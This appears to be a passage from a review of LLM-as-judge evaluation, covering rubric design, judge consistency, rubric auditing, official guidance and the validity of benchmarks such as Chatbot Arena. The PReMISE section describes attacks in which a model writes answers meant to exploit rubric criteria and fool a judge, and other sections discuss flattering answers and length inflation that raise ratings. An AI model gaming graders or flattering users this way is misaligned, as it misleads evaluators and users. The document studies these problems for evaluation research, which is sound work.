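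This is probably because the editor couldn't know which reading of an ambiguous clause the human graders had in mind. Suppose a clause says that a summary should be "focused", and some judges take this to mean short while others take it to mean on topic. Rewriting it as "short" makes the judges agree, but if the human graders meant "on topic", the judges who had read it correctly are now wrong too. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after the editor rewrote the contested clauses than after it rewrote random ones, though each difference could be due to chance. Han and Kim suggest using judges' disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using a few human verdicts or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

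The experiment was a weak test on HealthBench, where the rewritten criteria covered only 15% of the cases. Three of the five judges were Claude models, as was the editor, which may have made the editor's wording easier for them to agree on.

Some rubric edits bring judges' grades closer to people's. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, changed the rubrics for two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and compared their grades with those of people who had used the original rubrics. Most of the material was student essays. When they added context and three graded examples, and had the judge grade each criterion in a separate call, GPT-4o agreed more with people on every essay criterion. For word choice in one essay task, GPT-4o's Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, rose from 0.452 with separate calls alone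 to 0.554 with the examples and context. The same additions lowered Llama's from 0.547 to 0.507, so there may be no single best wording for all judges.

Huynh and colleagues also suggest that complicated rubrics reduce agreement, but the evidence is indirect. GPT-4o agreed least with people on the essay task with the most complicated rubric for an overall grade, where agreement was 0.437, compared with 0.695 and 0.629 on the other two. In that task, GPT-4o matched people better on nearly all the separate criteria than on the overall grade, while in the other two it usually did worse on the separate criteria. The tasks also involved different kinds of essay, so complexity may not be the cause.

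### One criterion at a time

A judge can check all the criteria in a single call or each one in its own call. Separate calls are the usual practice, but they cost more. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares the two methods, using open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters as judges. It finds that the verdict on one criterion often depends on which other criteria are in the prompt, and calls this rubric interference.

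On HealthBench, the largest judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict by both methods on 89% of the criteria, but all the verdicts matched on only 36% of the answers. The second figure is lower largely because one changed verdict is enough to stop an answer from matching. If each verdict changed independently 11% of the time, an answer with ten criteria would have no changes about 30% of the time. Random variation in the judges' output can't explain the changes, because repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time.

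The grades also depended on the order of the criteria and the presence of irrelevant ones. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with grades from 0 to 4, Qwen3-14B gave an answer the same grades only 26% of the time when the criteria were reordered. Adding criteria from unrelated conversations left all of Qwen3-32B's grades unchanged on only 20% of answers. The average gap between the grades Qwen3-32B gave when judging criteria together and when judging them separately rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight.

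In one example from another dataset, Qwen3-14B graded an answer about business ethics on a scale of 1 to 5. It gave 3 for both factual support and comprehension when it graded them separately. When it graded them together, along with readability, factual support fell to 2 and comprehension rose to 4.

The researchers trained the judges to analyse each criterion in a joint call as they would in a separate one. After training, Qwen3-8B's joint and separate grades matched on every criterion for 59% of ResearchQA answers, up from 22%. But again, consistency and accuracy didn't always improve together. On HealthBench, Qwen3-8B became more consistent, yet its joint verdicts matched those of GPT-4.1, the benchmark's usual judge, less often (73%, down from 77%). The other three models' agreement with GPT-4.1 rose by 0.4 to 2.9 points. Before training, Qwen3-8B matched GPT-4.1 less often with separate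 calls (73%) than with a joint one (77%), so separate calls don't guarantee better verdicts.

Comparisons with human graders give more support to separate calls, at least for checklists. In one experiment by Huynh and colleagues, judges answered yes-or-no questions about whether an answer had followed its instructions. GPT-4o's correlation with people was 0.167 when it answered all the questions in one call and 0.464 when it answered them separately. Llama's figures were almost the same. In the joint calls, the judges answered "yes" too often. For essays, the differences were much smaller and occasionally favoured joint calls.

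### Verdicts that don't follow the criterion

Standardising a rubric's wording is of little use if the judge doesn't apply it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the text of each criterion, without the conversation or the answer. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, and most of the criteria came from HealthBench. After the researchers corrected for the unequal numbers of passes and fails, the classifier still did better than chance, with some scores above 0.8 out of 1.

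This alone doesn't show that the judge is biased, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. In the earlier example of the baby with a fever, most answers would probably tell the parent to get medical help, while fewer would ask about drowsiness. Someone who had seen enough criteria could predict many verdicts without reading an answer, even if the judge were perfect.

The researchers therefore also tested whether the judge changed its verdict when it should. They used another model to write one answer that met a HealthBench criterion and one that violated it. The judge's verdict reversed as expected in only 37.7% of 493 such pairs. They then kept the answer and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict changed for 16.8% of answers from one model and 32.2% from another, whereas tossing a coin would have changed it about half the time.

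That is strong evidence that this judge often ignores the criterion's content, although some of the generated answers and criteria may have been faulty. It is weaker evidence about judges in general, because Qwen2.5-7B is small and old. Han and Kim cite the study as showing that a rubric's wording can drive scores, but Bagaria and colleagues say they haven't established causation.

Newer judges can also misapply reversed criteria. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the answer does not ask the user for more information. When Han and Kim tried it on an invented answer containing only follow-up questions, both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna marked the criterion as met. Claude correctly wrote in its explanation that the answer should fail, but then treated failing as meeting the criterion. A designer could avoid this mistake by rewriting the criterion as "asks the user for more information"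 and giving it negative points.

### Auditing and filtering criteria

Agreement among judges can hide problems, so some researchers test rubrics in several ways. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) audits reusable rubrics, meaning those that apply to many requests. It checks whether each criterion is well formed, whether judges agree when they use it, whether it helps them predict human preferences, and whether a bad answer can exploit it. In one example, a shop accepts returns of electronics within 30 days. A judge told to look for "helpful, factual, and clear" answers might give a high score to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day limit.

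The researchers tested how easily an answer can exploit a criterion by having one model write answers meant to score well while defeating the criterion's purpose. An attack succeeds if the judge gives the answer at least 7 out of 10 and another model, which can't see the score, confirms that it is an exploit. They made 500 attempts per criterion. The table compares five methods of producing rubrics. AgentEval starts from a task description, and the others start from human preferences.

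| Method | Agreement among judges (α) | Successful attacks | Human preferences predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.582 | 33.0% | 68.2% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.558 | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| PReMISE, before repairs | 0.531 | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| CritiQ | 0.358 | 43.9% | 68.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.319 | 29.7% | 68.7% |

Judges agreed least when using Auto-Rubric's criteria, yet those criteria were the hardest to exploit and the best at predicting preferences. Inverse CAI had the second-highest agreement and the most successful attacks. A designer who chose a rubric by agreement alone would therefore rank Inverse CAI far above Auto-Rubric. The attack figures are approximate, since human annotators confirmed about 73% of the exploits the checking model reported.

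Roy and colleagues also tried two repairs. The first kept only the criteria on which people's preferred answers usually scored higher, which raised the share of preferences predicted from 65.0% to 68.6%. The second rewrote criteria to close loopholes, for instance by capping the score of an answer with a particular fault. This cut the attack success rate from 46.4% to 36.0% and hardly changed agreement. The first repair may have improved agreement with people because, unlike Han and Kim's edits, it used human preferences.

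Another approach is to remove unreliable criteria. FinResearchBench II, for example, kept a criterion only if three judges agreed on all ten reports. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, show why this rule is wasteful. If each of K judges makes a mistake with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance that they all agree on M reports is

[(1 − ε)^K + ε^K]^M

With three judges, ten reports and a 5% error rate, the rule would discard about 79% of good criteria. It actually discarded about three-quarters of the criteria, though some of those were probably bad. The rule also becomes stricter as the benchmark tests more systems.

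Chen and colleagues instead estimate how reliably judges can apply each criterion:

q = (1 + number of answers on which all judges agree) / (2 + number of answers)

The method keeps a criterion if q is at least 0.80. With eight answers, the judges must agree on at least seven, which gives a q of 0.80, because agreeing on six gives only 0.70. The method needs at least three judges.

On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human verdicts, this filter raised the kappa between the judges' majority and people from 0.604 to 0.743. The rise came from an easier test, like PandaLM's, rather than better judges, because the filter removes the criteria that the judges disagree on. On two sets of financial tasks, it removed more than half of the criteria, and some of those may have covered things that matter to a reader. The filter also can't correct mistakes that all the judges share. On JudgmentBench,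 the judges marked between 56% and 63% of criteria as met, while people marked 47%.

### Shared code

Most research groups write their own judging software, so they solve the same problems in slightly different ways. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) offers free software with common defaults. It checks each criterion in a separate call, shuffles any answer options, and requires a reason for every verdict. The judge can also mark a criterion as one it can't assess, and the software normally leaves that criterion out of the score. Users can combine yes-or-no criteria, graded scales and unordered categories in one rubric, and the software calculates the judge's agreement with human verdicts.

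Even small defaults affect results. Autorubric adds up points much as HealthBench does, but by default it sets negative totals to zero. In the fever example, an answer that only suggested medicine would score −40% with HealthBench's formula and 0% with Autorubric's, the same as an answer with nothing useful in it.

Evaluations that share the same code, criteria and points can still use different judges. Rao and Callison-Burch used Autorubric to grade three research agents on ResearcherBench, which has 65 questions and 931 expert criteria. The last column comes from the benchmark's original evaluation.

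| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | Gemini 3 Flash as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, original evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.692 | 0.810 | 0.693 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.620 | 0.771 | 0.703 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 | 0.441 |

Changing the judge while keeping the same code and rubrics raised OpenAI's score by 15 points out of 100 and Grok's by 4. The ranking of Gemini, OpenAI and Grok stayed the same, but Gemini's lead over OpenAI was statistically significant with only one of the two judges. On individual criteria, the two judges agreed 78.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53.

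In a test on 80 invented chatbot conversations, no setting helped every judge. Turning off the shuffling of options lowered GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy by 4.3 points and raised Llama 3.1 8B's by 4.6. Removing the worked examples also hurt GPT-5.4-nano and helped Llama. Each setting was tested only once, so some of these differences may be noise. The gap between judges was much larger, with Gemini 3 Flash right 60% of the time and Llama 19% under the same default settings. Rao and Callison-Burch themselves warn that "consistency cannot establish construct validity", meaning that consistent scores may still measure the wrong thing.

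Reporting may be the easiest part to standardise. Han and Kim follow a checklist from another paper by Rao and Callison-Burch. The checklist covers the scale, the treatment of ties and unanswered criteria, and whether agreement refers to single verdicts or averages. With these details, a reader could have seen at once why MT-Bench reports both 66% and 85% agreement for the same judge.

### Official guidance

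Government bodies have begun to publish advice, but it is general and voluntary. The most specific is *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends using the same criteria, rubrics and graders for all the models in a comparison, and checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. It also recommends testing the grader for bias and recording any changes made to a rubric after seeing early answers. The document mentions two software packages, Inspect and Moonshot, that include many public benchmarks.

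It also warns that automated grading can push evaluators towards qualities that a machine can score easily and away from what they wanted to measure. CalibratedRubric's filter carries this risk because it keeps whatever judges can agree on.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of its own guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The notice announcing it, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. The international document, dated July, still cites that first draft. NIST's *Outline* for a broader standard on AI testing is at an earlier stage, and NIST invites comments on how the standard would fit with existing guidance from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC.

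The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to sign, comes closest to a requirement. According to the international document, the code requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible. This general standard doesn't prescribe a rubric or a judge.

### One rubric for everything, or one for each task?

A common rubric is much easier to audit. Attacking each of 20 general criteria 500 times takes 10,000 attempts. HealthBench has 57,237 criteria by the count in *CalibratedRubric*, so the same audit would take over 28 million. But a flaw in a common rubric does more damage because it affects every request.

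General criteria also tend to measure fewer distinct qualities. Roy and colleagues found that AgentEval's four criteria applied to 82% of requests on average but captured only about three. The 20 criteria in the first version of *PReMISE* applied to 58% of requests and captured about 15. Per-question rubrics are even more specific, and the clearest evidence for them is still the improvement in MultiChallenge's judge.

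Tailoring the points has less support than tailoring the criteria. Chen and colleagues varied the scoring by type of task, for example by giving practical usefulness five times the usual weight when the user had a decision to make. On financial reports, this scoring and simple yes-or-no scoring each produced a ranking of systems that had a correlation of 0.88 with the human ranking. Mislabelling 30% of the tasks narrowed the gap between the best and worst systems from 95 points to 84. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the task types matter, but a wider gap isn't necessarily more accurate.

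Comparing models doesn't require the same criteria for every request, which weakens the strongest argument for a common rubric, that it makes models comparable. HealthBench can rank assistants because it grades them all on the same conversations, using the same rubric for each conversation. A common rubric wouldn't make scores from different benchmarks comparable, since an 8 out of 10 is easier to earn on simple requests than on hard ones. A company choosing between two assistants for its customer emails can therefore write rubrics for those emails, as long as it tests both assistants with the same requests, rubrics, judge and prompt.

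## How much of what users want do these scores capture?

When a company tests assistants on its own customers' emails, the requests are realistic, but the customers rarely judge the answers. Public benchmarks have the same problem. The table shows where their requests came from and whose verdicts their designers used to check the scores. The last column is an inference from the others.

| Benchmark | Whose requests | Who gave the human verdicts | What they were asked | Parts of intent the score can reach |
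|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | The researchers' own | 58 people, mostly graduate students | Which conversation is better on each turn, or a tie | Explicit instructions, style, some correctness, one scripted follow-up |
| AlpacaFarm and AlpacaEval | Five existing test sets | 16 selected crowd workers | Which answer they prefer, with no ties | Explicit instructions, style |
| PandaLM | Written by people for the Self-Instruct project | Three trained annotators | Which answer is better, or a tie, judged on correctness, conciseness, clarity and other listed qualities | Explicit instructions, style, correctness in clear cases |
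| Arena-Hard | Chatbot Arena visitors | None of its own; Arena votes rank the models | Which answer is better | Explicit instructions, correctness on technical requests |
| WildBench | ChatGPT users | None of its own; Arena votes rank the models | Which answer is better | Explicit instructions, some context from earlier turns |
| MultiChallenge | Conversations built for the test | Human raters | Whether the final answer passes | Unstated needs and changes of mind, one at a time |
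| HealthBench | Conversations about health | Physicians | Whether an answer meets a criterion | Correctness, and unstated needs that a physician foresaw |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors' own | The visitor who made the request | Which answer is better, a tie, or both bad | Any part, if the visitor can tell |

Chatbot Arena is the only benchmark here in which the person who made the request also judges the answers. In the others, explicit instructions are the easiest part of a user's intent to assess, because anyone who reads the request can check whether an answer follows them. An unstated need affects the score only if someone wrote it down in advance, as with the nut allergy in MultiChallenge.

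Changes of mind are even harder to capture. MT-Bench and MultiChallenge include some, but the researchers scripted them in advance, so they don't depend on the assistant's answer. Real users often change their minds because of what the assistant has just told them.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* acknowledges that it neglects safety and that it combines accuracy, relevance and creativity in a single number. Users who need accurate answers therefore have to choose an assistant by the same score as users who want creative ones.

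### Why the agreement figures differ so much

People agreed with one another 66% of the time in AlpacaFarm and 81% of the time in MT-Bench, and PandaLM reports a kappa of about 0.85. These figures differ mostly because the researchers counted different things.

In AlpacaFarm, one crowd worker matched the majority of three others 66% of the time, with no ties allowed. A majority is easier to match than an individual because some individual errors cancel out. If the workers judged independently, a 66% match rate with the majority means that any two of them agreed 62% to 66% of the time.

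MT-Bench's 81% is how often two individuals agreed, leaving out ties. Including ties would lower it to 63%. The choices were also easier, because the answers came from models as unequal as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B. AlpacaFarm's workers probably had harder choices, since both answers in the comparisons they supplied for training came from the same small model.

PandaLM's kappa of 0.85 corresponds to raw agreement of about 91%, with ties as a third option. But Wang and colleagues removed disputed pairs to keep each annotator's agreement above 0.85, so the figure largely reflects their chosen cut-off. If the three annotators had split on all of the roughly 1,500 discarded pairs, at most one of the three pairings of annotators would have agreed on each. Raw agreement on the full set would then have been at most about 56%, below MT-Bench's 63%.

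Chance-corrected agreement between two people was roughly 0.23 to 0.32 in AlpacaFarm, 0.62 in MT-Bench without ties (0.45 with them), and 0.85 to 0.88 in PandaLM. This order reflects how hard the comparisons were more than how carefully people read the answers.

### From matching preferences to measuring intent

It is tempting to conclude that if a judge agrees with people, its scores show how well an assistant does what users intend. That conclusion needs at least five premises:

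1. The judge's verdicts match those of human raters.
2. A rater's verdict reflects a settled preference.
3. Raters prefer the answer that the person who made the request would prefer.
4. The answer that person prefers is the one that does what they intended.
5. The test requests resemble the ones that users make.

Judges match human raters fairly well on average, but can match them poorly on particular tasks. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge's scores correlated at 0.575 with the average of three human raters on an image-generation task, but at only 0.171 on an outreach task and 0.156 on inventing acronyms. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) compared seven judges with Chatbot Arena voters and found that, for all seven, the gap between judge and voters varied systematically with the length of the answers and with how creative or engaging they were. GPT-4.1 differed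 least from the voters in these respects, and the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano differed most.

People's general wishes for AI seem steadier than their ratings of particular answers. In PRISM, a public dataset in which people rated chatbots' answers from 1 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where the same person gave identical answers scores 15 to 90 points apart. They searched for gaps of at least 15 points, so the cases show that such gaps occur but not how often. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports a follow-up with 530 of the participants about 22 months later. When shown what they had written about how an AI should behave, 92% said it still represented their preferences, though some may have been reluctant to disown their words.

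The third premise, that raters want what the requester wants, is much weaker. Requests for brevity are the simplest example. If someone standing at the fridge asks for a quick answer about boiled eggs, a rater with time to read may still prefer a longer one.

What users want also depends on the topic. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) found that Arena visitors asking about computing cared most about accuracy, clarity, thoroughness and conciseness, while those asking about the arts and humanities cared more than others about creativity, humour and a range of viewpoints. A rater who applies one standard to both topics will misjudge what some users want.

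A rater may not be able to tell what an ambiguous request means. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) gives the example "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" One intended meaning in the dataset was who played the girl in the 2003 film. The model replied that the boy and girl have no names, which is true of the characters. The judge ignored its reference answer for the intended meaning and marked the reply correct, whereas a real user would have noticed the mistake at once and asked again. The researchers checked 30 of the judge's verdicts by hand, and this was the only error. But most of the judges in this report have no reference answer to show what the user meant.

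A judge can also miss the purpose behind a clear request. *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an excellent essay on molecular genetics, written for someone who needed ideas from genetics to apply to IT systems. Most judges would give it full marks. The paper's remedy is a separate criterion for how well the answer fits the user's purpose, but if the user hasn't stated that purpose, the judge has to guess it.

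### Pleasing answers that fail the user

The fourth premise can fail when users don't see what is wrong with an answer. Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data and so has an interest in criticising free votes, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer made up a line for Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*, which a user who has to ask about the film would struggle to notice. AlpacaFarm's workers disagreed with one another on more than a third of comparisons without any of them necessarily being wrong, so the 52% shouldn't be treated as an error rate.

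Flattery is another way to please users without helping them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) had three language models look for inappropriate agreement with the user in answers from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences that Anthropic published. Each model flagged between 31% and 42% of the answers, but the three agreed only moderately on which ones. These figures suggest that voters often see flattering answers, but they don't measure whether voters prefer them.

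Satisfaction can also fall once users check the result. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that carry out tasks on websites for users played by language models. When the agents failed at a task, the users' average satisfaction was 3.55 out of 5 on delivery and 2.39 after they had looked at the website. Some of that fall is misleading. Where a user had asked only for a draft, the agent was right to submit nothing, but the later rating still counted this as a failure. So checking the outcome doesn't necessarily bring a score closer to what the user wanted.

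Addressing needs that users haven't stated may even make people like an answer less. *AURA* (2026) describes an assistant that probes for such needs. When people compared answers side by side, the researchers concluded that the probing made the answers seem worse. They treat meeting a hidden need and general answer quality as different properties, and a benchmark that collects overall preferences measures only general quality.

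The fifth premise, about the requests, holds better for some users than for others. Arena-Hard and WildBench use real requests, but these come from people trying out chatbots on free websites, who aren't a cross-section of users. *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that a published set of 33,000 Arena conversations contains dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer. Arena also limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which rules out many requests to summarise or edit a long document.

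The argument is strongest when the request states everything the user wants and any reader can check the answer. It is most likely to fail when the user left something out or asked because they didn't know the answer.

### What people say they want and what they reward

PRISM allows a more direct test, because its participants said what they wanted before rating answers to their own prompts. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave helpfulness an average importance of 89.6, factuality 88.7, safety 80.5 and creativity 69.8. The survey had no question about length.

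Yet length had the strongest association with the ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, an answer that was one standard deviation longer got 5.6 more points, with other features held equal. The same increase in relevance to the prompt added 3.7 points. Language typical of refusals lowered the rating by 2.1 points, and phrases expressing caution made no difference, even though people considered safety important.

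The three researchers tested whether people who care more about a quality also reward it more. They found no clear effect when they measured the qualities from the text, for example by counting numbers and names as a sign of factual content. They did find one when they used other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the answer. For instance, people who gave factuality a high priority tended to prefer models that others perceived as factual.

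That result means ratings do reflect people's stated priorities to some extent, but perceptions depend partly on presentation. Participants saw longer answers as more factual, while the density of numbers and names barely affected how factual an answer seemed. If people reward what seems factual, a model can raise its ratings by writing more without getting any more facts right.

Participants in the study who had asked for shorter answers in their earlier conversations gave length less weight when they rated later ones. Their written feedback therefore predicted this preference, but the list of priorities didn't. A rater with average tastes would tend to choose answers that are too long for these people.

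### When raters differ from one another

The same data show that some people consistently care more about length than others. But knowing a person's own preferences raised the accuracy of predicting their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points for a better model of everyone's preferences combined. The median person had only six conversations, which left little data for learning individual preferences.

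Lasting disagreement among users matters for a benchmark even if it is hard to predict. Suppose 60% of users want detailed answers and 40% want short ones. A majority vote would choose the detailed answer every time, so a detailed model could have a win rate of 100% even though two in five users wanted a short answer. Adding raters would not fix this, because it would make the majority more certain to favor the detailed answer.

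There is less evidence on whole groups of raters than on individuals. The clearest evidence in the work described so far comes from *Whose Gold?*, where, when a judge agreed with only one of two pools of raters, it was the crowd workers barely more than half the time. Stable differences between raters aren't always large. HealthBench's physicians often disagreed, but differences between individual physicians explained very little of the disagreement. The studies behind MT-Bench and AlpacaFarm couldn't have revealed a split between groups, because each drew its raters from a narrow pool.

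### Is Chatbot Arena a good yardstick?

Arena-Hard, WildBench and AlpacaEval all cite their agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings as evidence that they work, so any fault in those rankings weakens that evidence. *The Leaderboard Illusion* makes the most detailed case against the rankings. Most of its authors work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site.

Their main complaint is about private testing. A developer could enter several unreleased versions of a model, see how each one scored, and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Even if all the versions are equally good, the highest of several noisy scores will usually be too high:

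E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂_k]

Here β̂_k is the estimated strength of version k, and N is the number of versions. For example, if ten identical versions each have a margin of error of 20 points, the best of the ten scores will be about 15 points too high on average.

To test this on the real site, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

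LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* answers the paper point by point. LMArena says any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, under a policy published in March 2024. It also points out that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the site never claimed to tell them apart. The paper's simulations show a gain of about 100 points from privately testing ten versions in one place, and about 50 points from testing twenty in another. LMArena objects that these figures depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary. Its own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes come in. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

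Fresh votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, as LMArena says, but not the part that comes from choosing the version voters like most. LMArena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Whether it is a benefit depends on whether the version voters like most is also the most useful. The programmer and blogger Willison, responding to an earlier and shorter reply, argued that letting developers hide their lower scores encourages them to game the system.

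The second complaint is about the data developers get from the site, since they can see the prompts that visitors send to their models. The paper estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. The researchers trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. The version trained without any won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard's requests. When Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, the model won 49.9%, while its score on the MMLU exam fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

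LMArena replies that this experiment used a language model as the judge, so it provides no evidence about human votes. That is a fair defence of Chatbot Arena, but not of Arena-Hard. The experiment shows that training on similar requests can double a model's Arena-Hard win rate without any gain in general knowledge. Some of the improvement may still help people who make such requests.

The third complaint is that the site had quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 public models to visitors. Old votes still count, but the prompts change over time. Non-English prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model withdrawn early keeps a rating based mostly on English prompts. In a small simulation with four models, withdrawing one halfway through changed the ranking of the other three.

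Whether these scores capture what users want depends more on what voters reward than on any of these complaints. Style control removes some of the effect of length and formatting, but researchers still don't know how much of that effect is bias. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of about 137,000 votes on the French government-backed arena Compar:IA, notes that earlier work couldn't settle whether style misleads voters or is a real sign of quality. Compar:IA describes its ranking as a measure of preference, not of accuracy.

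A ranking also can't show whether users are satisfied. According to Chen and colleagues' study of voters' rising standards, an average model on Chatbot Arena in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet "both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of the total at the start of that period and 20.6% at the end.

### Construct validity

A test's construct validity is how well it measures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists use the term when they test things they can't observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences, with 29 experts reviewing the papers.

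Of the papers reviewed, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Benchmarks for alignment often had this problem, because people disagree about what a word like "harmlessness" covers. "Helpfulness" is no easier to define, and judges' prompts define it in different ways. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

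Language-model judges appeared in 17.1% of the benchmarks and were the only scoring method in 3.1%, so most of these findings concern benchmarks scored in other ways. The review also covers only conference papers up to 2024, which leaves out benchmarks that companies released on their own.

Several recommendations from Bean and colleagues still apply directly to judge-based benchmarks. They advise designers to measure the parts of a broad quality separately, which MT-Bench's single score does not do. They also recommend describing the human raters, checking for meaningful differences between groups, and reporting the spread of subjective ratings instead of a single figure. PandaLM instead discarded the pairs its annotators disagreed on, though those pairs could have shown where people want different things from an assistant.
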